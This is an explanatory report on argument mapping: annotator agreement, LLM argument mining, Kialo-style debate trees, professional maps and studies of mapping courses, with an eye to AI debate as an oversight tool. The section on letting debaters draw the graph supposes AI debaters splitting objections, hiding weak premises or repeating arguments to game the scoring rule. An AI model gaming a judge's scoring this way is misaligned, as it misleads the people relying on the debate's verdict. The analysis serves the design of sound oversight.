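| Where does one argument end? | The Mill Lane sentence is one objection: traffic on a narrow lane would endanger pupils | It is two objections: the lane would jam, and the traffic would endanger pupils |
| Is a premise missing? | No: Weston's experience supports r directly | Yes: Weston's experience supports the unstated claim "shops here will lose no trade", which supports r |
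| Do the reasons for r work together? | No: the quieter centre and Weston's experience are separate reasons | Yes: the closure brings a benefit without harming trade |
| What does the parking sentence attack? | The step from Weston to this town | The claim that shops here will lose no trade |

How finely to divide a text depends partly on the purpose. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, describe a program that can merge statements if they paraphrase each other, elaborate the same point or form one chain of reasoning. They recommend merging for long texts and suggest skipping it when the user wants more detail.

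An argument with an unstated part is called an enthymeme. One example from Pirozelli and colleagues is that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college's board does not want to lose tuition fees. Their program added the premise that the teacher must follow the board's directives. The argument needs a premise like this, and an opponent can attack it once it is in the graph. The wording of an added premise also matters. "Closures never cost shops any trade" would connect Weston to the resident's town but is easy to refute, while "Towns exactly like Weston lose no trade" is much harder to refute but may not apply to the town.

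Reasons are linked if they support a conclusion only in combination, and convergent if each supports it independently. If the claim about trade fails, the quieter centre still counts in favour of r in Graph 1, where the reasons are convergent, but not in Graph 2, where they are linked. The case for Graph 2 is that being harmless to shops is not in itself a reason to close the bridge. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) leaves this distinction out of its scheme, noting that theorists still dispute whether it is needed and that it is often ambiguous in real texts.

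The parking sentence could be an undercut, showing only that Weston is a poor comparison, or a rebuttal, suggesting that shops here will lose trade. If the council then produces a survey showing that most customers arrive on foot, the undercut does not affect this evidence, but the rebuttal conflicts with it.

### How the layout changes the result

Under the h-categoriser, which ignores supports, r has a strength of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 if the Mill Lane sentence is treated as one objection with a strength of 1. Splitting the same sentence into two such objections lowers r to 1/(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.33, and splitting it into ten lowers r to 0.09. The grounded rule rejects r in every case, because one unanswered attacker is enough to defeat it.

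The grounded rule is not always immune to splitting, however. Suppose a supporter replies that the school is moving to another street before the closure begins:

| | One objection | Two objections |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | 0.50, rejected | 0.33, rejected |
| After the reply | 0.67, accepted | 0.40, rejected |

If the graph has a single objection about pupils, the reply defeats it and r is accepted, but if the traffic jam is a separate objection, it has no reply and r is rejected. Splitting an objection leaves the grounded verdict unchanged only when the resulting pieces are either all defeated or all undefeated.

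Weighting the attacks can limit this effect. With defences left out of the formula proposed in *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), giving each half of the Mill Lane objection a weight of 0.5 returns r to 0.50. But somebody has to recognise that the two attacks are halves of one objection. A rule that counts only the strongest attacker also gives 0.50 for both layouts, but it ignores a second objection even when that objection is independent.

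The choice between linked and convergent reasons matters for rules that count support. Suppose r has a base strength of 0.5, no objections, and two supporting reasons with a strength of 0.5 each. If the reasons are convergent, DF-QuAD gives r a strength of 0.88. If they are linked and the pair's strength is the product of their strengths, 0.25, r gets 0.63.

### How far trained people agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa (κ) or Krippendorff's alpha (α), both of which correct for chance. If two people choose the same target for an arrow 58% of the time and would agree 17% of the time by chance, κ is (0.58 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17) = 0.49. A variant of alpha, αU, compares stretches of text and accounts for differences in where they begin and end.

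Stab and Gurevych collected 402 essays from a website where students seek feedback on their English. Three annotators with a 31-page guide independently marked the argument components in 80 of them, with an agreement of αU = 0.77. Sentence-level agreement was κ = 0.88 for an essay's main claim and 0.83 for premises, but only 0.64 for intermediate claims. One annotator often left a sentence whole when the others split it. Sentences of the form "although X, Y" were particularly difficult, since X is arguably an objection to Y.

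Annotators then looked for links between components in the same paragraph, which gave 4,922 pairs to judge. Agreement (κ) was 0.71 for support and 0.74 for attack. The annotators had already settled on a common set of components, so these figures don't include disagreement about the components themselves. Raw agreement on support was 92%, mainly because most pairs have no link. When one annotator marked a support link, another marked the same link only 61% of the time.

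Peldszus and Stede (2013), in *Ranking the annotators*, tested 26 students on 23 German texts that the researchers had written. Each text was already divided into five segments, so the study measured only labelling and linking. The students had a five-minute introduction and about half an hour to read the guidelines. Their agreement (κ) was 0.58 for telling the central claim, supports and attacks apart, 0.49 for choosing the target, 0.46 for deciding whether a segment worked alone or in combination, and 0.38 for the whole graph. They were especially inconsistent in telling undercuts from rebuttals. When one student labelled an opponent's segment an undercut, another called it a rebuttal 47% of the time and an undercut only 15%.

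Peldszus (2014) reports in *Towards segment-based recognition of argumentation structure in short texts* that three experts did much better on the same texts, with a κ of 0.83 for the whole graph and 0.95 for support and attack. Two of them had written the guidelines, however, so these scores show how well people can do when they share an understanding of the scheme, and may not hold for newcomers who have only read it.

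Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse*, studied comments, forum posts, blogs and news articles about education. Three annotators could mark any stretch of text as a claim, a premise, background evidence, an objection or a reply to an objection. Their overall agreement (αU) was 0.48. They did not mark links between components, because the scheme treats each component's role as implying its relation to the claim. The study therefore has no score for agreement on links.

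Two later collections let researchers compare the two tasks. *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024) covers essays by school students, and *Towards Comprehensive Argument Analysis in Education* (2025) covers Chinese essays.

| Texts | Finding components | Linking them |
|---|---|---|
| Short German texts, experts | Already marked | κ 0.83 (whole graph) |
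| Short German texts, students | Already marked | κ 0.49 (target), 0.38 (whole graph) |
| Stab and Gurevych's essays | αU 0.77 | κ 0.71 (support), 0.74 (attack) |
| School students' essays | α 0.81 | α 0.58 |
| Chinese essays | κ 0.95 (boundaries) | κ 0.68 |
| Habernal and Gurevych's web texts | αU 0.48 | Not annotated |

The units and coefficients differ, so small gaps between rows mean little. But in all three collections of essays, people agreed more about the components than about the links.

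### Why real discussion is harder

The short texts suit the task because every segment supports a claim, attacks one or states the main point. People don't naturally write this way. When Peldszus and Stede collected 100 more texts from volunteers, they told the writers to make every segment relevant and to include at least one objection. They still had to correct the language, remove digressions, shorten some texts and discard ten (*An Annotated Corpus of Argumentative Microtexts*, 2016).

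Essays are longer but have a predictable structure. In Stab and Gurevych's collection, 62% of body paragraphs begin with a claim, and the annotators linked premises only within a paragraph. Without that restriction, each component in a typical 15-component essay could link to 14 others, compared with four in a five-segment text.

Web discussions have few of these advantages. Habernal and Gurevych first had to identify which of 990 comments and posts were meant to persuade readers about the topic. Only 53% were, and the annotators' agreement on this was κ = 0.59. Some writers left their position unstated or expressed it through sarcasm, and others moved to a neighbouring issue. When a writer had not stated the claim, the annotators had to write it down. Writers almost never stated Toulmin's warrant, so Habernal and Gurevych dropped it from the scheme.

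Agreement also depends on who does the labelling. When experts and students labelled the same 23 short texts, their κ values differed by 0.45. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) found a similar effect when people looked for arguments with unstated parts. Krippendorff's α ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 under the same guidelines, mainly because of who labelled each batch rather than what it contained.

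### How language models compare

By 2016, trained programs were nearly as good as people at finding components in essays. Stab and Gurevych's program had an F1 score of 0.87 for marking components in their test essays, while the annotators scored 0.89 when compared with each other. (F1 combines the share of proposed items that are correct with the share of correct items found, and 1 is perfect.) Finding which pairs of components were linked was harder, and the program scored 0.59 when given the components, against 0.76 for the annotators.

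Pirozelli and colleagues used GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini without training them on the essays. Their program finds the main conclusion, asks the model which components support or attack it, and then repeats the question for each of those components. On the essays, it scored 0.33 for finding components and 0.004 for finding the links between them. When the researchers supplied the correct components, the link score rose to 0.23.

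This is well below the annotators' 0.76, but the tests were different. A component counted as correct only if it matched the annotators' text exactly, and one wrong boundary also made every link to that component count as wrong. The program also had to find links across a whole essay, while the human score covers pairs within a paragraph. Part of the low score therefore reflects unfamiliar conventions about where components start and stop, but not all of it, because the program still did badly when given the correct components.

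It did better on short abstracts of medical trials. When given the components, it scored 0.52 for links, compared with 0.40 for an earlier trained system. Pirozelli and colleagues present this as an improvement on the state of the art, but the earlier system apparently had to find the components itself, so the comparison favours theirs.

*From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that fine-tuned language models hold the best results on the standard datasets, though well-prompted models can beat older trained ones at identifying relations. The advantage of fine-tuning may not carry over to new material. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) found that large reasoning models given no examples did better than smaller fine-tuned models on 481 pairs of arguments from the European Parliament. Three people with expertise in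 EU politics had labelled each pair as attack, support or neither, and their agreement ranged from κ = 0.30 to 0.54, so on some topics a model could differ from the reference labels about as often as one expert differs from another.

*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) tests models up to GPT-5.2 and still calls it an open question how closely language models can match human annotation of relations. Newer models may score higher, but a score against one set of human labels has limited meaning when the annotators disagree this much.

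### One correct graph or several

Pirozelli and colleagues also tested their program on 42 short arguments from a logic textbook, and this time the evaluators could accept a graph that differed from the book's. Two evaluators rated the graphs from 1 to 3 on completeness, faithfulness to the text, unstated premises, undercuts and the grouping of reasons, and the average ratings were between 2.85 and 2.96. These texts were much shorter than the essays, and only eight of the graphs contained undercuts. Still, the contrast with the essay scores raises the question of whether a text has only one correct graph.

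Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson think a text can have several correct reconstructions, and they designed their DeepA2 framework to allow for this. It uses a language model to rewrite informal arguments as logically valid ones, adding missing premises and connecting each step to the source text. Requiring validity rules out some reconstructions but still leaves more than one. For example, the inference from Weston to the resident's town becomes valid if we add either "closures never cost shops any trade" or "closures cost shops no trade in towns of this size". An opponent would use different evidence against each premise.

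Much of the disagreement between annotators looks like error, which supports the case for a single correct graph. Some of Peldszus and Stede's students almost always chose the first segment as the central claim, even when the next clause plainly marked it as a reason. Agreement on the whole graph was κ = 0.69 among the six students who were best at finding the central claim, compared with 0.38 for the full group. Stab and Gurevych's annotators also settled their differences in meetings and produced one reference version.

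However, annotators can settle a difference by adopting a convention. If they agreed always to split "although" sentences, κ would rise, but that would not show that leaving one unsplit is wrong. Peldszus and Stede doubt that annotators will ever agree perfectly on undercuts and rebuttals, because the choice often depends on interpretation. It is more plausible that a text rules out many graphs and leaves a few acceptable. For example, a graph in which the resident opposes the closure because the centre would be quieter is a misreading, but nothing in the letter settles whether the Mill Lane sentence contains one objection or two.

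### Letting debaters draw the graph

Unlike annotators of old essays, people running an AI debate can ask the debaters what they meant. Each debater could submit claims as separate nodes, add the premises it relies on and mark which reasons work together. Barnes and Christiano's rule that debaters must state separate claims already does part of this. The resident could say whether the jam on Mill Lane matters apart from the danger to pupils, so no annotator would have to guess.

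But a debater who wants to win would also choose the layout to suit the scoring rule. Under the h-categoriser, an opponent of the closure should split every objection as finely as possible. Under the grounded rule, splitting also helps if the supporters have too few turns to answer every piece. A debater may prefer to mark its own reasons as convergent, so that losing one does little damage to its case, and to leave its weakest premise unstated.

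The other side could be allowed to challenge the layout. A supporter might object that the jam and the danger to pupils are one objection, and the judge would ask whether each would still count if the other were false. That is a smaller question than whether to close the bridge, but the challenge uses up a turn. Judges might also disagree on the answer, as the students' κ of 0.46 on whether segments work alone or together suggests.

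A program could reduce the number of such rulings by computing the result for each side's layout and asking the judge to rule only when the winners differ. This takes little computation when only a few choices are disputed, but ten independent choices with two options each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 graphs. Before anyone mentions that the school is moving, both layouts of the Mill Lane objection defeat the proposal under the grounded rule, so the judge can ignore the difference. After that reply, the winner depends on the layout, and the judge has to decide whether a traffic jam on Mill Lane is by itself a reason to keep the bridge open to cars.

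## Argument trees built by crowds

Anyone who posts a claim on Kialo chooses which existing claim it answers and whether it supports or opposes that claim. Kialo and similar sites therefore show what an argument graph looks like when many contributors build it themselves, without an annotator having to interpret what they meant.

### How Kialo works

The entrepreneur Errikos Pitsos launched Kialo in 2017. It has a public site and a classroom version, Kialo Edu, whose help pages explain the rules. A discussion begins with a thesis or several rival theses. Participants then add short claims, each a "pro" or a "con" to the thesis or to another claim.

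In the bridge debate, the proposal to close the bridge (r) would be the thesis. The objections about trade (a) and ambulances (b) would go below it as cons. The replies to those objections (c and d) would be cons one level further down. Each label describes only a claim's relation to the one directly above it, so c is a con even though it supports closing the bridge.

Kialo Edu's *Participant Roles and Permissions* lists six roles, which determine what a participant may do. Viewers can open the discussion, and Suggesters can propose claims. Writers can add claims directly, and Editors can also change, move or delete other people's claims. Admins and the Owner decide on suggestions and manage the roles. According to Kialo Edu's *Responding to Suggestions* (2022), a suggested claim stays hidden from other users until an Admin accepts it. If someone suggests a branch of claims, the Admin has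 to accept them from the top down. The Admin can also ask for changes and set the suggestion aside until its author responds.

Editors can mark a claim for review, and Kialo Edu's *Marking a Claim for Review* lists eight faults. A claim may lack evidence, be unclear, be abusive, repeat another claim, make more than one point, belong somewhere else, have no logical connection to the claim above it, or not be an argument. An editor would probably mark "The mayor owns a bicycle shop" as unrelated, a fault that cannot be detected with Dung's rules.

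One claim can also appear in several places. Suppose c and d both rely on a consultant's report, and someone posts a claim with evidence that the consultant made an error. Kialo Edu's *Moving/Linking a Claim* explains that a Writer can link this claim under both c and d. An edit to the claim, or to anything below it, then changes it in both places. The debate is therefore a graph with shared evidence, although it still looks like a tree on the screen.

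On Kialo Edu, users can rate each claim's impact on the claim above it from 0 to 4 if an Admin has switched voting on. The site's *About Voting* defines impact as veracity plus relevance, but also says that a true claim with little relevance has little impact, which would fit multiplying the two better than adding them. Either way, a low score doesn't show whether voters thought the claim was false or irrelevant. Users vote on the thesis separately, so its score may not match the votes on the claims below it.

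### Who keeps the map in order

Mark Klein's Deliberatorium, developed at MIT, requires more structure than Kialo. Users separate a question from its possible answers, then argue for or against each answer. Closing the bridge and running a shuttle bus would be rival answers to the question of how to reduce traffic. On Kialo, the shuttle bus would have to be an objection to closing the bridge or a thesis of its own. Each post should make one point and be in the right place, and moderators certify posts that meet both requirements.

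Klein and Luca Iandoli tested the system with about 220 students at the University of Naples, who discussed biofuels for three weeks and wrote several thousand posts. Moderating that many posts takes a lot of work, because the moderator has to compare each one with the existing map and often explain a correction. If each post took five minutes, 3,000 posts would take 250 hours, or more than an hour per student.

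Debategraph, founded by Peter Baldwin and David Price, works more like a wiki. Users can enter questions, positions and arguments, link distant parts of a map, and maintain the map by editing each other's entries. Posts don't have to wait for approval, but nobody in particular is responsible for spotting duplicate entries.

### The shape of the trees

Researchers have copied Kialo's debates several times, using different methods. The average in the last column is the number of claims divided by the number of debates or trees.

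| Collection | Debates or trees | Claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Durmus and colleagues, 2019 | 741 | 47,219 | 64 |
| Copy from January 2020 | 1,511 | about 308,000 | 204 |
| Copy from June 2020 | 1,628 | 124,312 unique | 76 |
| Kialo's own count, July 2023 | over 18,000 | over 720,000 | about 40 |

The first row comes from *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* (2021), and *Learning From Revisions* (2021) uses the June 2020 copy. The January 2020 figures come from a revised version of *Who has the last word?* (Boschi, Young and colleagues, 2019), which left out trees with fewer than 20 claims. That raises its average, but linking may also help explain why it is so high. A tree has to repeat a linked claim, and everything below it, everywhere the claim appears, whereas a count of unique claims includes it once.

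A few huge debates also pull the average up. The median tree in the January 2020 copy had 68 claims, a third of the mean. A tree that size can't be both broad and deep. If every claim had four replies, the thesis and the three levels below it would contain 85 claims.

Most claims in a tree of this size probably have no reply. Every claim except the thesis replies to exactly one other claim, so a tree of 68 claims has 67 replies. If each answered claim has four replies, only about 17 claims have been answered and the other 51 are leaves. *Characterizing the Structure of Online Conversations Across Reddit* (2022) found a similar pattern, in which some threads are extremely large or wide but long chains of replies are rare.

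Pros and cons are close to even in number. In the vast majority of trees that Boschi and colleagues studied, between 40% and 60% of the replies were pros. The data in *Exploring Discourse Structures for Argument Impact Classification* contain 13,060 pros and 12,459 cons. A con to a con helps the thesis, so these counts don't mean that opinion on the theses was evenly divided.

Claims on Kialo get few votes. The site reported just over a million votes in July 2023, or about 1.4 per claim, whereas Kialo Edu's gauge of how many people have voted on a claim fills up only at ten. The data from Durmus and colleagues have an impact label for 7,386 claims, about 16% of the total. Of those, 58% were labeled "impactful", 20% "medium impact" and 22% "not impactful". The claims without labels may have had too few votes, or voters who disagreed, so these percentages are weak evidence about the average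 claim.

### When the last reply decides

Boschi and colleagues wanted to help readers who have time for only part of a large debate, so they calculated where in a tree the accepted claims tend to be. They turned each tree into a graph of attacks and applied the grounded rule. They treated every pro as necessary for the claim above it, so a claim is rejected if any of its cons is accepted or any of its pros is rejected.

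In their model, each reply is a pro with probability q and stands with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that a claim with k replies stands is then

[q · p + (1 − q)(1 − p)]ᵏ

When pros and cons are equally common, q is ½ and the expression becomes (½)ᵏ, whatever the value of p. A claim with two replies stands a quarter of the time, and a thesis with ten replies stands about one time in a thousand. A thesis therefore becomes more likely to be defeated as it gets more replies, even if most of them are good arguments for it.

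Much of this harshness comes from the strict reading of support. If someone refutes the claim that the centre would be quieter, the proposal to close the bridge is rejected, even if nine other good reasons support it. Boschi and colleagues acknowledge that this reading may not suit informal debate. They chose it because they wanted only the most defensible claims to survive in places where misinformation is common.

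Boschi and colleagues also found that the location of accepted claims in the Kialo data closely followed that of the leaves, because an unanswered claim stands by default. This finding depends less than their other one on how support is interpreted. Excluding the leaves from the count didn't remove their influence, since they still determined which claims above them stood. A leaf may be unanswered because it is right or because nobody read that far. The researchers stress that "justified" means only that nobody has rebutted the claim yet.

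### Why crowd-built trees sprawl

Adding a claim directly below the thesis takes less effort than finding the right place for it. A newcomer who wants to say that a proposal will hurt shops only has to read the proposal. To check whether someone has already said so, they may have to open several branches, and a reply deep in one of them will have fewer readers. Visitors also see claims near the thesis first, so those claims probably get most of the votes. Kialo Edu's *Guided Voting* describes a tool that leads students through every claim they haven't voted on yet, which suggests that they vote unevenly without it.

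The same habit produces duplicates. Kialo shows writers a list of existing claims with similar wording, but Kialo Edu's *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* warns that the list is not exhaustive and advises users to look around the discussion themselves. "Shops will lose trade" and "retailers depend on passing cars" may make the same point, though they share no important words. The number of pairs that could be duplicates rises from 2,278 in a tree of 68 claims to 20,706 in a tree of 204.

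Even after someone notices a duplicate, merging is thankless work, because the person doing it has to choose a wording, combine two sets of replies and perhaps annoy both authors. Improving a single claim is much easier. *Learning From Revisions* describes how users suggest new wordings, which moderators approve or reject, and uses the resulting history to study what makes one version of a claim better than another. But a tree in which every claim is well worded can still contain many duplicates.

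### A map made by professionals

Paid researchers can do the reading and merging that volunteers avoid. The Society Library, a non-profit that maps public disputes, did this for the debate over Diablo Canyon, California's last nuclear power plant. Its head, Jamie Joyce, describes the work in *Your Attempt To Refute Argument Maps Will Not Work*, a reply to a blogger that the language model Claude reworded in the blogger's style. By her account, the map contains 5,862 arguments, claims and pieces of evidence from more than 5,000 references, including hearings on earthquake safety, government archives and activists' videos.

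The work took about 8,000 hours, or 82 minutes for each of its 5,862 items. The researchers stopped when the grant ran out, and Joyce calls the result messy and unfinished. Paying people also doesn't remove the problem of duplicates, because that many items make about 17 million pairs to check.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who receives grant applications for projects like this and turns them down, argues in *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) that real disagreements rarely break down into premises and conclusions. His example is the claim that COVID lockdowns hurt the economy. Even if everyone accepted it, whether lockdowns were bad would still depend on how large the harm was, what the benefits were, how to compare the two, and whether civil rights matter more than either. He thinks a diagram with more circles is better but still misleads, because it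 presents a matter of degree as a chain of logical steps.

He also thinks that arguments seldom depend on a factual error or a named fallacy. On a panel about why people disagree over the risks of AI, the best explanation he heard was that some people trust a theoretical argument about very rapid progress, while others give more weight to the fact that things rarely change so fast. Both sides could accept every item on a map and still disagree. Another of his objections is that hardly anyone wants to argue more carefully, so a website for doing so will struggle to attract users.

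Joyce replies that maps are for readers, not for the people arguing. She compares them to a trial record, which is more useful to the judge, the jury and the appeal court than to the lawyers who produced it. Her intended users include a council member who must vote tomorrow and hasn't read the research. She thinks a good map would contain the long list of further questions in Alexander's lockdown example, with a node for each one. Her organisation's maps have more than 20 kinds of link, including "qualifies" and "makes less probable", so they aren't limited to strict deduction.

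This answers the objection about users and part of the objection about structure. A map can show that the lockdown dispute involves both economic harm and civil rights, but the council member can't learn from it how much economic harm would justify restricting those rights. Joyce agrees that maps don't resolve disagreements about how to frame an issue. She says users could add weights or probabilities, but they would need a defensible way to choose them. Her council member doesn't read all 5,862 items, because the Society Library turns the map into a shorter "decision-making model". Someone has to decide what to leave out of that model, and the reader has to trust that choice or go back to the map.

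Some of Alexander's readers defended maps as a shared record. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said that writing points down lets people move on without worrying about losing them. Another recalled someone who accepted the first step of an argument and then denied the second on exactly opposite grounds. A written record makes this evasion easier to catch, and Barnes and Christiano made their debaters state separate claims for a similar reason. But a third warned that people distrust very long chains of reasoning from strangers, and that a tool for producing more of them would increase that distrust.

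### Which faults AI debaters would share

Several of these problems come from relying on volunteers. An AI debater doesn't have to be persuaded to take part, and it can read the whole tree before adding a claim. It also has a reason to go deep into a branch, because it wins by finding the opponent's weakest point, wherever that is. The number of turns, rather than a lack of readers, limits how deep it can go.

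Crowd-built trees also lack consistent speakers. *High Quality Real-Time Structured Debate Generation* (2020) used Kialo to train a debating system and found that most paths through a tree would make nonsensical debates, because each claim has to fit only the one above it and may be written by a different person. The researchers had to select paths on which each of two speakers kept to one viewpoint. In an AI debate, each side defends one answer throughout, so the transcript shouldn't need this filtering.

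A model could also supply some of the missing votes. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) trained two small models on Kialo's impact labels to guide an AI debater. The models predicted the right label for 67% of supporting claims and 72% of rebuttals. In the data described earlier, a program that always answered "impactful" would have been right 58% of the time, although the two studies prepared the data differently. Models trained on these labels learn what Kialo's users found convincing, which may not be what is true, and so does a debater trained on their scores.

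AI debate trees are likely to contain duplicate arguments too. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may produce the same objections more often than a varied crowd would. *ARGORA* (2026), a system in which models write the arguments for a debate graph, instructs them not to rephrase the argument they are answering. But in the first round each model sees only the main argument, not the other models' replies, so two of them can still give the same reason. Debaters may also repeat themselves on purpose if the scoring rule counts each copy as a separate argument.

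Merging no longer has to depend on someone volunteering for it. Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Guided Sensemaking*, describe a platform on which people write ordinary prose and three AI agents help to organise it:

- The Reflector turns a participant's draft into a personal graph of claims and evidence.
- The Socratic Guide asks questions about gaps and unstated assumptions, which the participant may ignore.
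- The Curator adds the finished text to a shared graph, groups related arguments and merges near-duplicates, keeping links to the original posts.

Bhatia and colleagues expect the shared graph to have very little redundancy, but they leave evaluating the design to future work. The links to the original posts matter because a merge can be wrong. For example, if the Curator merged the two objections about Mill Lane, the reply that the school is moving would seem to answer both. An opponent of the closure could use the links to show the judge that the jam was a separate point.

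In an AI debate, the debaters could do most of the searching for duplicates, just as they could challenge each other's layout of the graph. The judge would compare only the two claims in dispute. Merging would then be done by someone who benefits from it, which volunteer sites have never managed. This works less well when repetition suits both sides, but in that case neither side can gain much from it.

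Other faults depend little on who writes the tree. The turn limit in an AI debate also leaves some claims unanswered, and these can decide the verdict. Alexander's objection about weighing applies to AI debates too. Two debaters could agree that closing the bridge would delay ambulances by ten seconds and make the centre quieter, but no further claim about either fact would settle which matters more. The objection is weaker for questions like how many primes are below a limit, where every step has a definite answer.

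Making maps easier to write could even increase the work of checking them. Joyce says her organisation now uses AI to build maps ten times the size of the Diablo Canyon map. At one minute per item, a person would need almost 1,000 hours to check a map that large.

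## Whether argument mapping improves human reasoning

People make several claims for argument maps, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Practice in drawing maps may improve a person's later reasoning without a map. Drawing a map may help a person think through the case it describes. Reading someone else's map may help a person judge the case it describes. A debate judge is in the reader's position, but most of the research is about students who learn to draw maps.

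### Courses in mapping

In a mapping course, students typically receive a short text, draw the argument it contains and get comments from an instructor. *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) pooled 26 studies that tested students at the start and end of a one-semester course. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations of the test scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical student at the end of the course would outscore about 76% of the students at the start. In the 15 studies where mapping was the main activity, the average gain was 0.85 standard deviations.

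Students also improve without any special course, by 0.11 over a semester according to Van Gelder, which leaves about 0.6 for the mapping course. Teaching critical thinking usually has a smaller benefit, averaging 0.30 across 341 studies in a 2015 review by Abrami and colleagues, according to TUM Clearinghouse's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal*, a summary for teachers.

This makes mapping look twice as effective as the average method, but the two figures come from different kinds of study. Many of the mapping studies had no control group, so the 0.11 comes from other students elsewhere. Many are also unpublished, which makes them harder to check, and some used software from van Gelder's own project. The courses with the most mapping also had more homework and more skilled teachers, so the maps may not have caused their larger gains. Van Gelder describes a large randomised trial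 as the ideal test and says that nobody had run one.

Abrami's review suggests another explanation for the gains. Teaching that combined discussion, work on realistic problems and mentoring had the best results, with an average effect of 0.57 across 19 studies. A good mapping course includes much of this, so it might do nearly as well without the maps.

### The Princeton seminar

*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) added a control group. The treatment group was 105 first-year Princeton students who took a twelve-week seminar between 2013 and 2017, in classes of fifteen. They drew maps of arguments from philosophy papers, such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". The researchers recruited 56 other first-year students as controls, mainly ones who had wanted a place in the seminar but could not get one. Both groups answered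 logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester.

The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly at the end than at the start, and the control students answered 0.5 more. Cullen and colleagues report an effect of d = 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 1.04.

That figure is not directly comparable with van Gelder's. It appears to be the difference between the groups divided by the spread of the students' gains, which was about 2.9 questions. Dividing instead by the spread of their starting scores, 4.1 questions, gives about 0.5. Adjusting for starting scores also reduces the seminar's advantage from 2.1 questions to 1.5, or a little under 0.4 on the same scale. This is still a useful gain, but much closer to the average in Abrami's review.

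Cullen and colleagues also compared essays. A grader scored 15 essays from the seminar and 44 from a philosophy lecture course with the same readings and topics, without knowing which students had taken the seminar. The seminar essays were better organised and more accurate, and they showed more understanding, with an overall effect size of 0.87. The confidence interval is wide, from 0.26 to 1.48, because there were so few seminar essays.

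### What the courses leave open

Students were not assigned to the Princeton seminar at random, and it gave them much more than training in argument mapping. They spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets and typically three in class, or roughly 100 hours over the semester. Three instructors helped each class of fifteen and commented on drafts and finished work. The students rated the course 4.9 out of 5, and the number who planned to major in philosophy quadrupled. The control students had no training in argument analysis. Cullen and colleagues say their design cannot show how much of the improvement was due to visualisation.

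A fairer comparison would give both groups the same practice and give maps to only one. Dwyer's (2011) doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, partly published with Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart, comes close to this. In one study, students took a six-week critical thinking course that used either maps or outlines with indentation to show which claim each reason belonged to. Both groups did better on inductive reasoning than students who took no course. Both had practiced putting reasons and objections under the claims they concern, which doesn't require boxes and arrows.

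The choice of test also affects the results. Most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen and colleagues point out that its two forms share some identical or barely changed questions, so a student may see the same question before and after the course. In recent studies that used both this test and LSAT questions, the effect on the LSAT questions was a third as large.

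*Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of mapping in higher education, found in a February 2024 literature search. It classes 34 of them as quasi-experiments, which normally means the researchers did not assign people to groups at random. Twenty-six studies had fewer than 50 participants, and 16 either gave no training in the software or did not mention any. The review's classification probably makes the field look slightly weaker than it is, because it has no separate category for randomised experiments, even though the review includes randomised work by Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart.

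Small studies without a control group are still common. *Promoting critical thinking through argument mapping* (Crudele and Raffaghelli, 2023) tested one group of Italian undergraduates three times over four days. *One intervention, several benefits* (2024) followed 24 trainee teachers through an online course. Both report improvement, but neither design separates the effect of the maps from the effects of practice and repeated testing.

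If the gains from mapping courses are real, an organisation that employs debate judges could use such a course to train them. Such gains would be a reason to teach the judges to draw maps, not to give them maps of the debates. The training would take 100 hours, longer than the 91 hours it would take to check the whole six-level debate tree.

### Drawing a map of the case at hand

Drawing an argument map makes a person decide what role each statement plays in the argument, which might help them even if they never draw another map. In one of Dwyer's experiments, 136 psychology students read 30 statements for and against a US Supreme Court decision on the right to bear arms. Each student then had 20 minutes to complete a partly finished map or outline, or to write a summary. Immediately afterward, they took a memory test with a maximum score of 24.

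| Exercise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Completing a map | 9.4 |
| Completing an outline | 7.8 |
| Writing a summary | 4.8 |

Both structured exercises were clearly better than a summary, but the difference between the map and the outline was small enough to be chance. The comparison with the summary is not entirely fair, because the students with maps and outlines received 18 of the 30 statements already in place, while the others started with a blank page. Dwyer also left out students who had completed less than a third of their exercise, which may have removed different kinds of people from each group. The test measured memory of the text, so a student could do well by remembering the reasons for the decision without being able to tell whether it was right.

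Groups can draw maps together, but the evidence on this is thin. A 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer covers twelve experiments, with 1,235 learners, on software that helps students argue about a subject with each other. TUM Clearinghouse's *Does computer-supported collaborative learning promote students’ argumentation skills and knowledge acquisition?* summarises the results:

| Comparison with unsupported groups | Effect (d) | Experiments |
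|---|---|---|
| Quality of argumentation, all software | 0.39 | 12 |
| Quality of argumentation, scripts | 0.91 | 5 |
| Quality of argumentation, maps | 0.17 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the subject, all software | 0.00 | 12 |

Scripts tell each student what to contribute and when, much as the rules of a debate do. The result for maps was not statistically significant, and two experiments are too few to show that scripts work better. The result most relevant to judging is that students who used the software argued better but knew no more about the subject than students without it. The software's largest effect, 0.79, was on tests of what students knew about good argumentation. The effect was 0.40 in the two experiments that measured whether what students said was plausible and correct.

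Intelligence analysts, like debate judges, must reach conclusions from incomplete and conflicting evidence. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, funded work on group reasoning in its CREATE programme, including SWARM, in which groups developed their analyses on a shared online platform, and BARD, in which they built Bayesian networks. These systems combined group discussion with several other aids, so if a group did well with one of them, that would not show that drawing arguments was the cause.

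### Remembering what a map contains

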